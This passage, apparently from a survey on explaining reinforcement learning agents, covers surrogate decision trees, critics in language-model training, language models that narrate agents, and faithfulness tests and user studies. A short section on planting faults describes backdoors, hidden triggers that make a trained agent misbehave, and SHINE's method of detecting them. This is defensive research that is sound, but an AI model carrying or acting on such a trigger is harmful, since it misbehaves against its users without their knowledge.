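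SYMPOL's trees lost little or no performance relative to the network on three of the five tasks, but on Lunar Lander they scored nearly 300 points lower. Trees are better suited to tasks with categorical inputs. In one grid world with lava, SYMPOL scored 0.953 and the network scored 0.760.

On Cart Pole, simplified soft trees scored 499.5 in Silva and colleagues' tests but 128 here. Imitation trees scored 66.3 in their tests and at least 446 here. Differences this large between implementations make it hard to rank the competing methods.

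Reading one of SYMPOL's trees revealed a fault that was not apparent from the agent's score. The agent had to cross a grid with lava to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. The tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava. Marton and colleagues then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck, as expected from the tree. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree included a rule for walking to the goal.

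### Agreement, return and readability

Researchers can judge a tree by how often it agrees with the original actor, how much return it gets, and how easily people can read it. A tree can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor in which higher agreement does not mean higher return. With one choice of its length, the agent starts in the middle and has 60 steps. A trapdoor 18 steps to the left leads to a reward of 60. The right end has a slightly smaller reward, say 59.5, and the left end has none. The best policy walks left and drops through the trapdoor. The table compares this policy with two very simple trees, counting agreement over the states that each tree visits.

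| Tree | Actions that match the best policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | 19 of 20 | 0 |
| Always go right | 1 of 20 | 59.5 |

The first tree matches 95% of the actions but fails completely, because its only mistake makes the agent walk past the trapdoor. The second tree gives the wrong action almost everywhere but loses only 0.5.

VIPER's weights wouldn't fix this. Trying to go down where there is no trapdoor ends the episode with no reward, so the worst Q-value is 0 and every mistake in the table has the same weight of 60. The exact loss in value, V(s) − Q(s,â), distinguishes the two trees because it is 60 for missing the trapdoor and 0 for nearly every step to the right, after which the agent could still turn back. Anyone with a Q critic can add up this loss for a finished tree, which is a better check than counting matches.

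Agreement is also hard to interpret when the original actor is stochastic. If a PPO agent takes the road with probability 0.6, a tree that always takes the road matches only 60% of the agent's sampled actions. Yet the tree's expected return is 5.39, higher than the agent's 5.234.

A tree policy's individual decisions can be easier to follow than the policy as a whole. VIPER's 769-node Pong tree has a depth of at most 16, so a person can trace any one decision through 16 comparisons or fewer, but understanding the whole policy means keeping track of 385 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It treats VIPER's trees as explainable because a computer can list the rules behind any action, but deep trees as not interpretable because people can't do the computation themselves.

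Silva and colleagues asked 15 people to predict an agent's actions using a tree, a list of rules or a simplified neural network. People were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated them more usable. The study's hypotheses were about speed and ratings, so it is weaker evidence about the accuracy of people's predictions.

Smaller trees are easier to read, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fits trees to neural actors and then prunes them step by step. Removing a redundant node doesn't change the agent's actions. For example, a node that tests whether the wind is above 6 is redundant if the branch leading to it already requires wind above 8. Other cuts change the agent's actions in some states, and the tree must then be re-evaluated for both agreement with the neural actor and return.

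### Explaining the network or replacing it

If a decision tree replaces the network as the agent, its rules accurately describe how the agent chooses actions, even if they differ greatly from what the network did. If the network keeps running, the tree's rules are only a hypothesis about how the network chooses.

A readable policy can behave differently from the network it replaces. VIPER's tree for a simplified version of Pong had 31 nodes and played perfectly in testing, but a formal check found that the paddle could miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network didn't have this fault. Bastani and colleagues added a node to correct it and then proved that the repaired tree never loses, but the proof doesn't apply to the network. Similarly, Verma and colleagues' programs can't be used to explain why the network they replaced crashed on new tracks,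 because the programs didn't crash there.

The choice of training states depends on what the tree is for. A tree that will run by itself needs examples from its own trajectories, as in VIPER. *ReShap* (2026) fits its surrogates only to states that the original policy visits, to keep them faithful to how that agent behaves. This makes sense for explaining the network, since a small tree then doesn't waste splits on states the network never reaches.

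But even perfect agreement on those states doesn't show which inputs the network uses. In the earlier example, a warning light is on whenever the wind is strong. Suppose the network responds only to the light, and the tree splits on the wind. The tree has three nodes, agrees with the network on every trip and earns the same return, yet it gives the wrong reason for every decision. To discover this, the analyst has to test the network on a strong wind with the light off. The analyst can also have the network label such states and add them to the tree's training data, but the labels may be arbitrary if the network wasn't trained on similar states.

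Replacing the actor also makes the old critic out of date, because the critic's values predict returns under the old actor's behaviour. SYMPOL avoids this because its critic learns from the tree's own episodes. If the tree was instead trained to imitate the old actor, the analyst has to train a new critic on the tree's behaviour before using values to explain the tree.

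## Critics and explanations in language models

A small decision tree cannot replace a large language model, but the model's states and actions are already readable text. When reinforcement learning trains the model to solve maths problems or write code, the model is the actor. The critic, if there is one, estimates how likely an unfinished answer is to turn out right.

### The value of an unfinished answer

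A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The state is the question plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common setup for PPO in which a correct final answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, earlier tokens get no reward, and there is no discounting. V is then the probability that the model will reach a correct answer from the current state.

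At the junction, the analyst needed to know where each route led before using V to compare them. In a language model, the next state is the old text plus the new token, so the Q-value of a token is the V of the text with that token added. An analyst can compare two possible tokens by running the critic twice. The change in V from one token to the next equals the token's advantage. This stops working when an action is a whole message or a tool call, because the reply from the user or the tool is uncertain.

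An accurate critic could therefore show where an answer went wrong. If V is 0.6 before a step and 0.1 after it, the step lowered the chance of success by 0.5. PPO's training signal is less precise. With λ = 1, a common setting, its advantage estimate is the final reward minus V before the step. If the answer fails, the mistaken step gets −0.6, and so does any correct step just before it if V was also 0.6 there. The correct step's penalty cancels out only on average, because 60% of answers that continue from that step succeed and give it +0.4.

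### What GRPO removes

Many developers train without a critic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three reasons: a separate critic can double the memory needed, its predictions for partial answers are often wrong, and its early errors destabilise training. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) replaces it with a comparison between answers:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
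2. A checking program or a reward model, which is a network trained to score answers, gives each one a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation.
4. It uses the result as the advantage in a clipped update like PPO's.

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same number, so if a wrong answer has one bad step and fifty good ones, the number doesn't show which step was bad.

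An analyst of a GRPO model still has the token probabilities, the sampled answers and the rewards. The probabilities show which tokens the actor favours, but not whether those tokens lead to correct answers. The average reward of a group of sampled answers estimates V for the question as a whole. Comparing a correct answer with a wrong one may suggest where they diverged, although they can differ in hundreds of places. A reward model can help explain which answers training encouraged, but it is not used when the trained actor generates text.

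The analyst can also stop an answer at any point, let the model finish it many times, and count how often the continuations succeed. With 50 continuations, the standard error of the estimated success rate is at most about 0.07. Checking 20 points in one answer takes 1,000 continuations, which is a lot of computation during training but may be practical for a single answer that someone wants to understand.

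### How accurate the restored critics are

Several research groups have started using critics again for long reasoning. *CVPO* (2026) cites value-based methods that outperform GRPO on various mathematical tasks. However, tests that compare the critics' token-level values with the results of repeated continuations suggest that these values are still poor evidence.

Wang and colleagues examined an answer in which the model went from a correct step to the false claim that an equation's only solution was x = 0. Using repeated continuations, they found that this lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but the PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.036. Across many answers, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time early in training and 45.91% at the end, compared with about 50% for guessing.

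Their alternative, TPPO, makes the critic add up one contribution per token. By Bayes' rule, a token changes the log-odds of success by

log [ P(token | the answer will succeed) / P(token | the answer will fail) ]

If a token is three times as likely in answers that go on to succeed, the odds triple, and a V of 0.5 becomes 0.75. These contributions would make a convenient explanation, but Wang and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees that the critic learns the true ratios. They compared three critics for the same fixed actor:

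| Critic | Direction correct, all changes | Direction correct, changes larger than the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, squared error | 50.51% | 51.19% |
| Standard, cross-entropy loss | 50.70% | 51.14% |
| TPPO | 52.71% | 53.94% |

The best critic was only slightly better than chance. Yet TPPO raised the average maths scores of two models by 7.0 and 8.4 points over PPO. As with the simulated robots discussed earlier, a critic can improve training without being accurate enough to explain individual decisions.

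*Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that the critic's predictions barely change within an answer, even when the true chance of success changes sharply. During training, the critic got better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but its predictions varied less within each answer. The critic may therefore identify an answer as probably wrong without showing where the mistake is.

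They trace this partly to the training loss. Every position in an answer has the same target, the final reward R. If vₜ is the prediction at position t and v̄ is the average prediction over all T positions, the loss splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ (vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ (vₜ − v̄)²

The second part penalises any variation within the answer. If a correct answer has two positions with predictions of 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is 0.09 + 0.04. Predicting 0.7 at both would remove the 0.04. However, over enough answers the true probabilities would still give the lowest average loss, so this penalty can't explain the flatness by itself. The second cause Li and colleagues give is that neighbouring positions share nearly all their text, so they produce almost the same update many times.

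They therefore trained the critic on only three well-separated positions per answer. This reduced its squared error for changes within an answer by 36% when measured 30% of the way through, by 11% at 60% and by 21% at 90%, but most of the error remained.

Other projects report explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic predicts. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, notes that a negative value means the critic adds noise to the advantages instead of removing it. A positive value can also be misleading, because a critic that only recognises hard questions can explain much of the variation between answers but none of the variation within an answer. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cautions against comparing the explained variance of critics that work with different policies, since the policy affects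 how predictable the returns are.

*SPPO* (2026) drops token-level values and has the critic estimate only how solvable the question is. A 1.5-billion-parameter critic was enough to train a 7-billion-parameter actor, and this pair had the highest average score in the comparison. But this estimate doesn't evaluate individual steps, so it explains little more than GRPO's group average does.

### Critics that answer in words

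A critic can also be a language model that writes its evaluation. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains one to comment on states, much as a chess annotator comments on positions. A language model combines possible next moves and the critic's comments on the resulting positions into a new comment on the original position. The critic is then trained to write that comment for the original position.

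Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, apply the idea to agents that hold conversations and use tools. A single language model plays every role, with a different prompt for each. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The algorithm takes a recorded step, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.
2. The model writes a short prediction of what will happen after the next state.
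3. It merges the reward, the next state and this prediction into one description, with more emphasis on what comes first. This is the counterpart of a Bellman backup, and the emphasis takes the place of the discount factor.
4. Training makes the model more likely to produce such a description from the original state and action alone. A slow-moving copy of the model writes the targets.
5. The model reads one or more predicted futures for an action and writes a critique of it.
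6. It revises the action in light of the critique, and the actor learns to produce the revised action directly.

For the road, the last stretch might be described as "delivers the parcel". After one backup, the description of the middle stretch becomes "drives on, then delivers the parcel", and another backup extends this to the junction. For the bridge, a well-trained model would predict a delivery in 80% of its samples and a fall in 20%. With only one sample per critique, as in the main experiments, four in five critiques at the bridge would not mention falling. Hong and colleagues say less predictable environments may need more samples.

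They compared the method with PPO and GRPO on the guessing game 20 Questions and on simulated customer service for a shop. The table shows success rates averaged over three runs.

| Method | 20 Questions, 7B model | 20 Questions, 32B model | Shop, 7B model | Shop, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.2% | 24.0% | 31% | 52% |
| GRPO | 18.4% | 25.6% | 32% | 49% |
| Natural-language critic | 26.0% | 32.1% | 42% | 56% |

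The gains in the shop task were much smaller for the larger model. On maths problems, where the whole answer counts as one action, the method had no clear advantage.

The researchers also tested the critic alone by having a separate language model read each critique and estimate the chance of success. These estimates explained 33% of the variation in outcomes on new shop tasks, compared with 18% for an untrained critic and 41% for an ordinary critic that outputs a number. The written critiques therefore contain information about value, though less than the numbers from a critic trained to produce them.

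### Whether the critique explains the action

This test checks a critique's overall verdict but not its reasons. A critique might correctly predict that a customer-service agent will fail but attribute the failure to the wrong message. Hong and colleagues prove that, at convergence, the critiques preserve the order of the true Q-values, but only under assumptions that they admit are hard to ensure. Even if the order is correct, some of the stated reasons could be false.

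A critique more plausibly explains how the actor changed during training, because the model reads it before revising the action and the actor learns from the revision. When Hong and colleagues gave the model raw examples of what happened instead of critiques, the 7B model's success rate in the shop fell from 42% to 24%. But a revision can reflect only part of a critique. Suppose the critique is that the agent didn't check the customer's identity and was curt. If the revised message checks the identity but is just as curt, only the first objection can explain the change. An analyst could delete each objection in turn and see whether the revision changes.

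After training, the actor runs without the critic, as in other actor-critic agents. The actor never receives a critique of an action it takes after training, so the critique can't have led it to choose that action.

### Language models that narrate another agent

Some language models explain an agent they did not help train. *TalkToAgent* uses five GPT-4.1 agents to answer questions about a SAC agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. A coordinator chooses an analysis tool, and an explainer describes the result. The other three write, check and debug code for alternative policies and for splitting the reward.

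The tools include Shapley-based attribution for the actor's output, rewards split by component and time, and simulations of what would happen under other actions. The split rewards come from a simulated run rather than the SAC critic, so they don't show what the critic predicted.

With a few examples in its prompt, the coordinator chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions. The smallest model tested scored 88.7%. These figures measure whether the system interpreted the question correctly. The researchers assessed the written explanations only qualitatively, so there is no error rate for them.

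Some claims in the sample answers go beyond the results. In one simulation, the pumps ran at fixed voltages for 200 seconds and control got worse. The explainer concluded that "the original controller's adaptive actions are superior for maintaining stability", but one alternative tested over one short period can't support such a general conclusion. In another answer, attribution showed that the level error in the second tank had the largest effect on the first pump. The explainer added that the agent was adjusting the pump to correct that error. This may be true, but an attribution of +5.8 measures the error's effect on the output, not the agent's goal. The original text also gave readers no sign of a mistake in the attribution code. The researchers later corrected the mistake, which slightly changed the results and the accompanying text.

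### How often the narrators were wrong

Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues measured such errors in *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (2025). They trained PPO agents on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and gave language models the state, the action, the attributions and a description of how the game works. Experts scored each explanation from 0 to 2 for soundness, which means describing the action's effects correctly and connecting them to the goal. A second score, fidelity, measured whether the explanation mentioned the features with the largest attributions.

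The table shows average soundness on Lunar Lander. With search, a model repeatedly criticised and rewrote its explanation. Fine-tuning used 500 checked examples for each game.

| Model | One attempt | With search | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.93 | 2.00 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.51 | 1.90 | – |
| GPT-4o | 1.05 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.72 | 1.22 | 1.81 |
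| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.90 |

On the first attempt, 27–42% of the explanations from large general-purpose models scored 0, as did more than 63% of those from the two smaller Llama models. A typical error was to say that an engine countered a tilt that it made worse. All of these models are now old, and o1-preview already had a perfect score, but on only 15 states, each explained three times. Even if the 45 explanations were independent, a model with a true error rate of 6% would make no errors about one time in sixteen.

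An explanation can also get a perfect score without being faithful. The soundness score requires a link between the action and the goal, so a true account of a bad move could get 0, while an invented good reason could get 2. The fidelity score checks which features the text mentions, but not whether the agent used them as described.

Language models that judged the explanations were worse at finding errors than at recognising good explanations. A panel of three caught 66% of the unsound explanations and correctly identified only 1 of the 12 partly sound ones. Belouadah and colleagues found that a few correct, well-phrased statements often led the judges to overlook vague ones. The search method may encourage this kind of writing because it awards up to 2 points for fluency.

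In the earlier Shapley example, the wind reading raised the probability of taking the road by 0.325, and the fuel reading raised it by 0.125. A narrator could easily add unsupported claims to these results by writing, "Strong wind and ample fuel led the vehicle to choose the road, because it judged the bridge too dangerous."

| Claim | What the attributions support |
|---|---|
| The wind and fuel readings made the road more likely. | Both effects, given the chosen definition of a missing feature. |
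| The wind was strong and there was plenty of fuel. | Neither. The narrator has to get this from the readings themselves. |
| The vehicle judged the bridge too dangerous. | Nothing. The attributions would be the same if training had simply made the road more likely in this state. |

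## Testing explanations on agents and on people

An explanation needs one test for whether it is true of the agent and another for whether it helps a person do something. "The vehicle took the road because it judged the bridge too dangerous" could be false and still help a passenger predict that the vehicle will take the road tomorrow. A complete list of the actor's weights would be true but wouldn't help the passenger make that prediction.

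### Removing the supposed cause

Researchers often test an explanation's faithfulness by removing the features, states or training data it marks as critical and measuring how far the agent's performance falls (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025, *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Removing the same amount of supposedly unimportant material should make little difference. To "remove" a state, they usually replace the agent's action there. Cheng and colleagues report that interfering with just 10% of an agent's steps can reduce its reward substantially.

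A poor explanation can pass this test because some moments are dangerous for any agent. A random turn of the wheel on a bridge is disastrous whatever the network was responding to. An explanation that marks every step on a bridge would score well without containing any information about this agent. A comparison with the simple rule "mark every step on a bridge" would reveal the problem, unlike a comparison with randomly chosen steps.

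A good explanation can also fail a test based on expected return. Suppose the vehicle always takes the road in strong wind, but always takes the bridge if an analyst removes the wind reading. The reading determines the route, yet removing it lowers the expected return only from 5.39 to 5. The change in the actor's action probabilities would show the full effect.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out how such tests differ in what they compare, how they assess each comparison and how they combine the results. These choices can reverse a ranking of explanations. Suppose the vehicle takes the road with probability 0.6 by default. Seeing one or both of two warning signs adds 0.3, and the fuel reading adds 0.05. One explanation credits the left-hand sign and another credits the fuel reading. One test removes the credited input to see whether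 the choice needs it. Removing the fuel reading lowers the probability by 0.05, but removing the left-hand sign changes nothing because the other sign is still there, so the fuel explanation ranks higher. Another test hides everything except the credited input to see whether that input is enough. The sign then raises the probability by 0.3 and the fuel reading by only 0.05, so the sign explanation ranks higher.

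### Predicting actions in new states

If an explanation captures how an agent chooses, a reader should be able to use it to predict the agent's actions in states the explanation didn't cover. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) automates this test in the open-world game Crafter. A language model reads a written explanation and predicts the agent's decisions in unseen states, and the explanation's score is the accuracy of these predictions.

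The language model may already be able to play the game, so it could make many correct predictions without any explanation. The score should therefore be compared with the same model's accuracy without one. Agents with unusual habits make the best test cases, and the paper points out that a good explanation should show a policy's own preferences rather than general knowledge of Crafter.

Even a large gain in forecasting accuracy doesn't establish that an explanation has identified the cause of an agent's behavior. If the vehicle takes the road on 95% of trips, the forecast "it always takes the road" is 95% accurate but contains no reason for the choice. The surrogate tree that split on the wind would have forecast every ordinary trip correctly, even though the network responded only to the warning light.

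FAX, the paper's own method for producing explanations, verifies claims only with tools that check the agent's decisions directly, for example by editing a state and observing what the agent does. It can also use Shapley-based attributions and HIGHLIGHTS summaries, but not to verify claims. Editing a state reliably shows what the agent does in that state, though someone still has to judge how far the result generalises.

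### Planting a fault

When researchers build a fault into an agent, they know the true cause of its behaviour and can check whether an explanation finds it. Such faults include the hint pixels in Atari frames, the Space Invaders agent's inability to see its own ship, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a trained agent misbehave. Cheng and colleagues' method, SHINE, looks for states where a trigger is probably active, isolates the features that matter to the agent's decisions in those states, and retrains the policy to ignore them.

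Suppose an engineer plants a fault by training the vehicle to take the bridge whenever there is a yellow sticker on the road sign. A saliency method that highlights anything bright would highlight the sticker without detecting its effect on the actor. The engineer should therefore also apply the method to an agent without the fault, given the same image, and check that the sticker is not highlighted. Planted faults are also usually simpler than natural ones, so a method that finds the sticker might miss a fault that appears only at a particular combination of wind and speed.

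### How often researchers test explanations on people

Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed in 2022, and Saulières counted 55 in 238 papers, both just under a quarter. For explainable AI as a whole, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found human evaluations in 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%. That search relied on terms such as "user experiment", so it could have missed studies that used other words. Surveys also select their papers differently, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning researchers are more careful.

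The type of study matters too. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers who do test on people commonly rely on self-reports, such as how well participants think they understand the agent. They recommend tasks with a right answer:

- Predicting the next action is easy to mark, but participants may guess it, and the explanation can't mention the action.
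- Identifying the agent's goal covers longer-term behaviour, but someone has to train several agents with different rewards.
- Finding a change to the state that would alter the action is easy to check, but proving that it is the smallest such change takes a lot of computation.

They also recommend a group that receives no explanation, to show what people can work out for themselves.

*XRL-Bench* (2024) evaluates explanations with five automatic measures of fidelity and stability, without human participants. It argues that people tend to favour simple explanations, so relying too much on their judgement may reward persuasiveness. This is a strong objection to using self-reports, but a weaker one to testing people on tasks with a right answer.

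Even an objective task may not measure whether an explanation is faithful to the agent. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), 30 people with training in reinforcement learning looked at a decision tree and worked out which action it would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. Their accuracy measures how easy the tree is to follow. The paper separately measures how well the tree matches the policy it imitates, by how often the two choose the same action.

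### Reward bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues gave 124 people with no background in AI a two-hour session with their small strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to choose one of four areas of the map to attack. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, everyone described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

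People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005). When the groups were pooled, people who saw reward bars scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was marginally significant (p = 0.086). The tutorial may explain part of the bars' benefit, because it introduced them as the agent's prediction of its future score, and participants got credit for saying that the agent tried to maximise its score.

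The bars also helped people notice a less obvious trait, the agent's exaggerated fear of harming friendly units. All eight participants who spotted it had seen reward bars. This would happen about 0.4% of the time if the bars made no difference, although the researchers picked this theme from 18 because it differed between groups. The equivalent evidence for saliency maps is weaker. Of the 15 people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to dying, 10 had seen the maps, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

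The explanations did not reliably help people predict the agent's actions. Accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved over time. When the agent made a counterintuitive choice, no group did better than guessing. At three decision points, people given both explanations were the least accurate and the control group was the most accurate. People given both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

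### Reward bars with policy summaries

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS. After exclusions, 127 people judged agents on a simulated motorway and 159 judged Pac-Man agents. Participants saw either important or randomly sampled moments, with or without reward bars. They compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

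Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both games. Without the bars, important moments were better than random ones only in Pac-Man, and with them the choice of moments made no significant difference overall. Confidence and satisfaction did not rise along with accuracy, and in the motorway game these ratings didn't differ between groups.

The effect of the bars is hard to isolate because groups with bars saw still images, while the others saw videos. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task also suited the bars, because the bars displayed the agent's priorities almost directly. In Pac-Man, the researchers had determined each agent's preferences partly from its Q-values, so the correct answers weren't independent of what the bars showed.

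The agents were also trained in the same way as the Hybrid Reward Architecture, whose component values don't reliably predict what an agent will collect. Participants could therefore correctly identify the agent's priorities from bars that poorly predicted what it would collect.

### Identifying what an agent was trained to do

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people could infer an agent's overall goal from an explanation of a single moment. They trained four deep Q-networks on Ms. Pac-Man with different rewards:

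- +1 for each dot eaten
- +1 for each energy pill or ghost eaten
- +0.5 for each step survived
- −0.5 for each step survived, so that the agent tried to lose a life as quickly as possible

A hundred people recruited online each answered 16 questions, four for each of four explanation methods. One method showed a video of what the agent had done from a similar position during training. Another used temporal reward decomposition to show, in words and a chart, the rewards the agent expected on each of the next 40 steps. The third was a SARFA saliency map, and the fourth was a sentence stating the agent's next action.

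For each question, participants chose one of the four goals and rated their confidence. Towers and colleagues explained each of 20 game positions for all four agents, so the position itself gave no clue to the goal, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. In the table, the third column covers answers marked "confident" or "very confident", and the ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Ease of identifying the goal | Reported understanding |
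|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 57% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 37% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Each method received 400 answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of 25%, with a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points if the answers were independent. The results for the next action and the saliency map are within two standard errors of 25%.

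Participants who saw the expected rewards did better than chance mainly because of one agent. They recognised the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, but averaged about 30% on the other three. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so they could identify it from the sign alone. Participants who saw a sentence about the next action also did well on only one goal, survival, which they recognised 46.5% of the time. But they chose survival for 36% of all their answers, so part of that success came from a general preference for that answer.

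Only with the video did people do clearly better than chance for every goal, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating energy pills and ghosts. If people had guessed, about 5 in 100 would have got at least three of a method's four questions right. With the video, 44 in 100 did, compared with 9 for the expected rewards, 8 for the next action and 5 for the saliency map.

With the saliency maps, the most popular answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that, for a given goal, the parts of the picture people considered important differed from those the network used. The maps may still have been faithful, because SARFA is designed to explain a single action, and the pixels that affect one move may reveal little about a long-term goal.

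**Confidence and accuracy.** Participants were confident or very confident in 47% of their answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were right. With the next action in words, the "very confident" answers were right just 20.8% of the time. Confidence was informative only for the video, where accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. (The five "very unconfident" answers are too few to count.)

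The ratings of ease and understanding were also a poor guide to how accurately participants identified the agent's goal. Participants rated the sentence about the next action almost as highly as the video for helping them understand the goal, but identified it about half as often with the sentence. The expected rewards led to the second-highest accuracy but received the lowest ratings, so a study that measured only reported understanding would have ranked these methods in the wrong order.

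Although the video succeeded, it shows what the agent did, not how the network chose its actions. People might have done just as well after watching ordinary play, but the study had no comparison group that did so. Three of the four methods, all except SARFA, came from earlier work by members of the team.

Towers and colleagues also report that some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, and that the survey had no attention checks after its opening questions. The agents sometimes played badly, so one that ran into a ghost while trying to survive could easily look like one trying to lose a life.

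### Why the results don't form a ranking

SARFA maps helped people solve chess puzzles, but people who used them in Ms. Pac-Man did no better than chance. The chess maps explained the correct move, which was what the players had to find. Reward bars helped people compare an agent's priorities but did not reliably help them predict its next attack.

| Study | Task | Baseline | How the agent chooses |
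|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues | Describe the agent and predict its attacks | A group with no explanation | Highest sum of component Q-values |
| Septon and colleagues | Compare the agent's priorities | Videos of randomly sampled moments | Highest sum of component Q-values |
| Towers and colleagues | Pick the agent's goal from four | Guessing | Highest Q-value |

A gain over one of these baselines can't be compared with a gain over another. The participants also ranged from students in a two-hour laboratory session to people who typically finished an online survey in 14 minutes. Gyevnar and Towers regard the lack of standard benchmarks as a major limitation of the field.

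### Which findings carry over to actor-critic agents

In all three studies, the agents chose actions directly from their Q-values, so reward bars and expected rewards described the values that determined each choice. In an actor-critic agent, they would describe only the critic, not the actor that chooses the action, so their benefits would need to be tested again.

The findings about people probably carry over to a PPO agent. There is no obvious reason why someone who is overconfident about a deep Q-network would judge a PPO agent's explanations more cautiously, or cope better with too much information. The video and the sentence about the next action also don't need a critic, but their accuracy would depend on how distinctive the new agent's behaviour was.

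Some user studies have tested explanations of actor-critic agents. The 31-student survey of saliency maps and the study of generated counterfactual states used A3C agents, and the main study of critical states used SAC agents. None of these studies tested reward bars. *xSRL* also explains SAC agents, and reports user studies and fidelity scores. One score measures how closely its risk estimates match the values produced by the agent's policy. The lowest normalised error among agents modified for safety was 33.2%, but even a perfect match wouldn't show that the actor responded to the risk.

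Testing reward bars on an actor-critic agent would require a discrete SAC agent with a split critic. The researchers would first find states where the actor favours the action with the highest Q-value and states where it doesn't. Participants would then predict the agent's most likely action in a mix of both, with one group seeing the bars and another seeing no explanation. If the actor and critic agree in 90% of states, someone who always picks the action with the highest total Q-value will be right 90% of the time on a random sample, but never in the states where the actor and critic disagree. The group without bars might do better in those states, and reporting only average accuracy would hide this.
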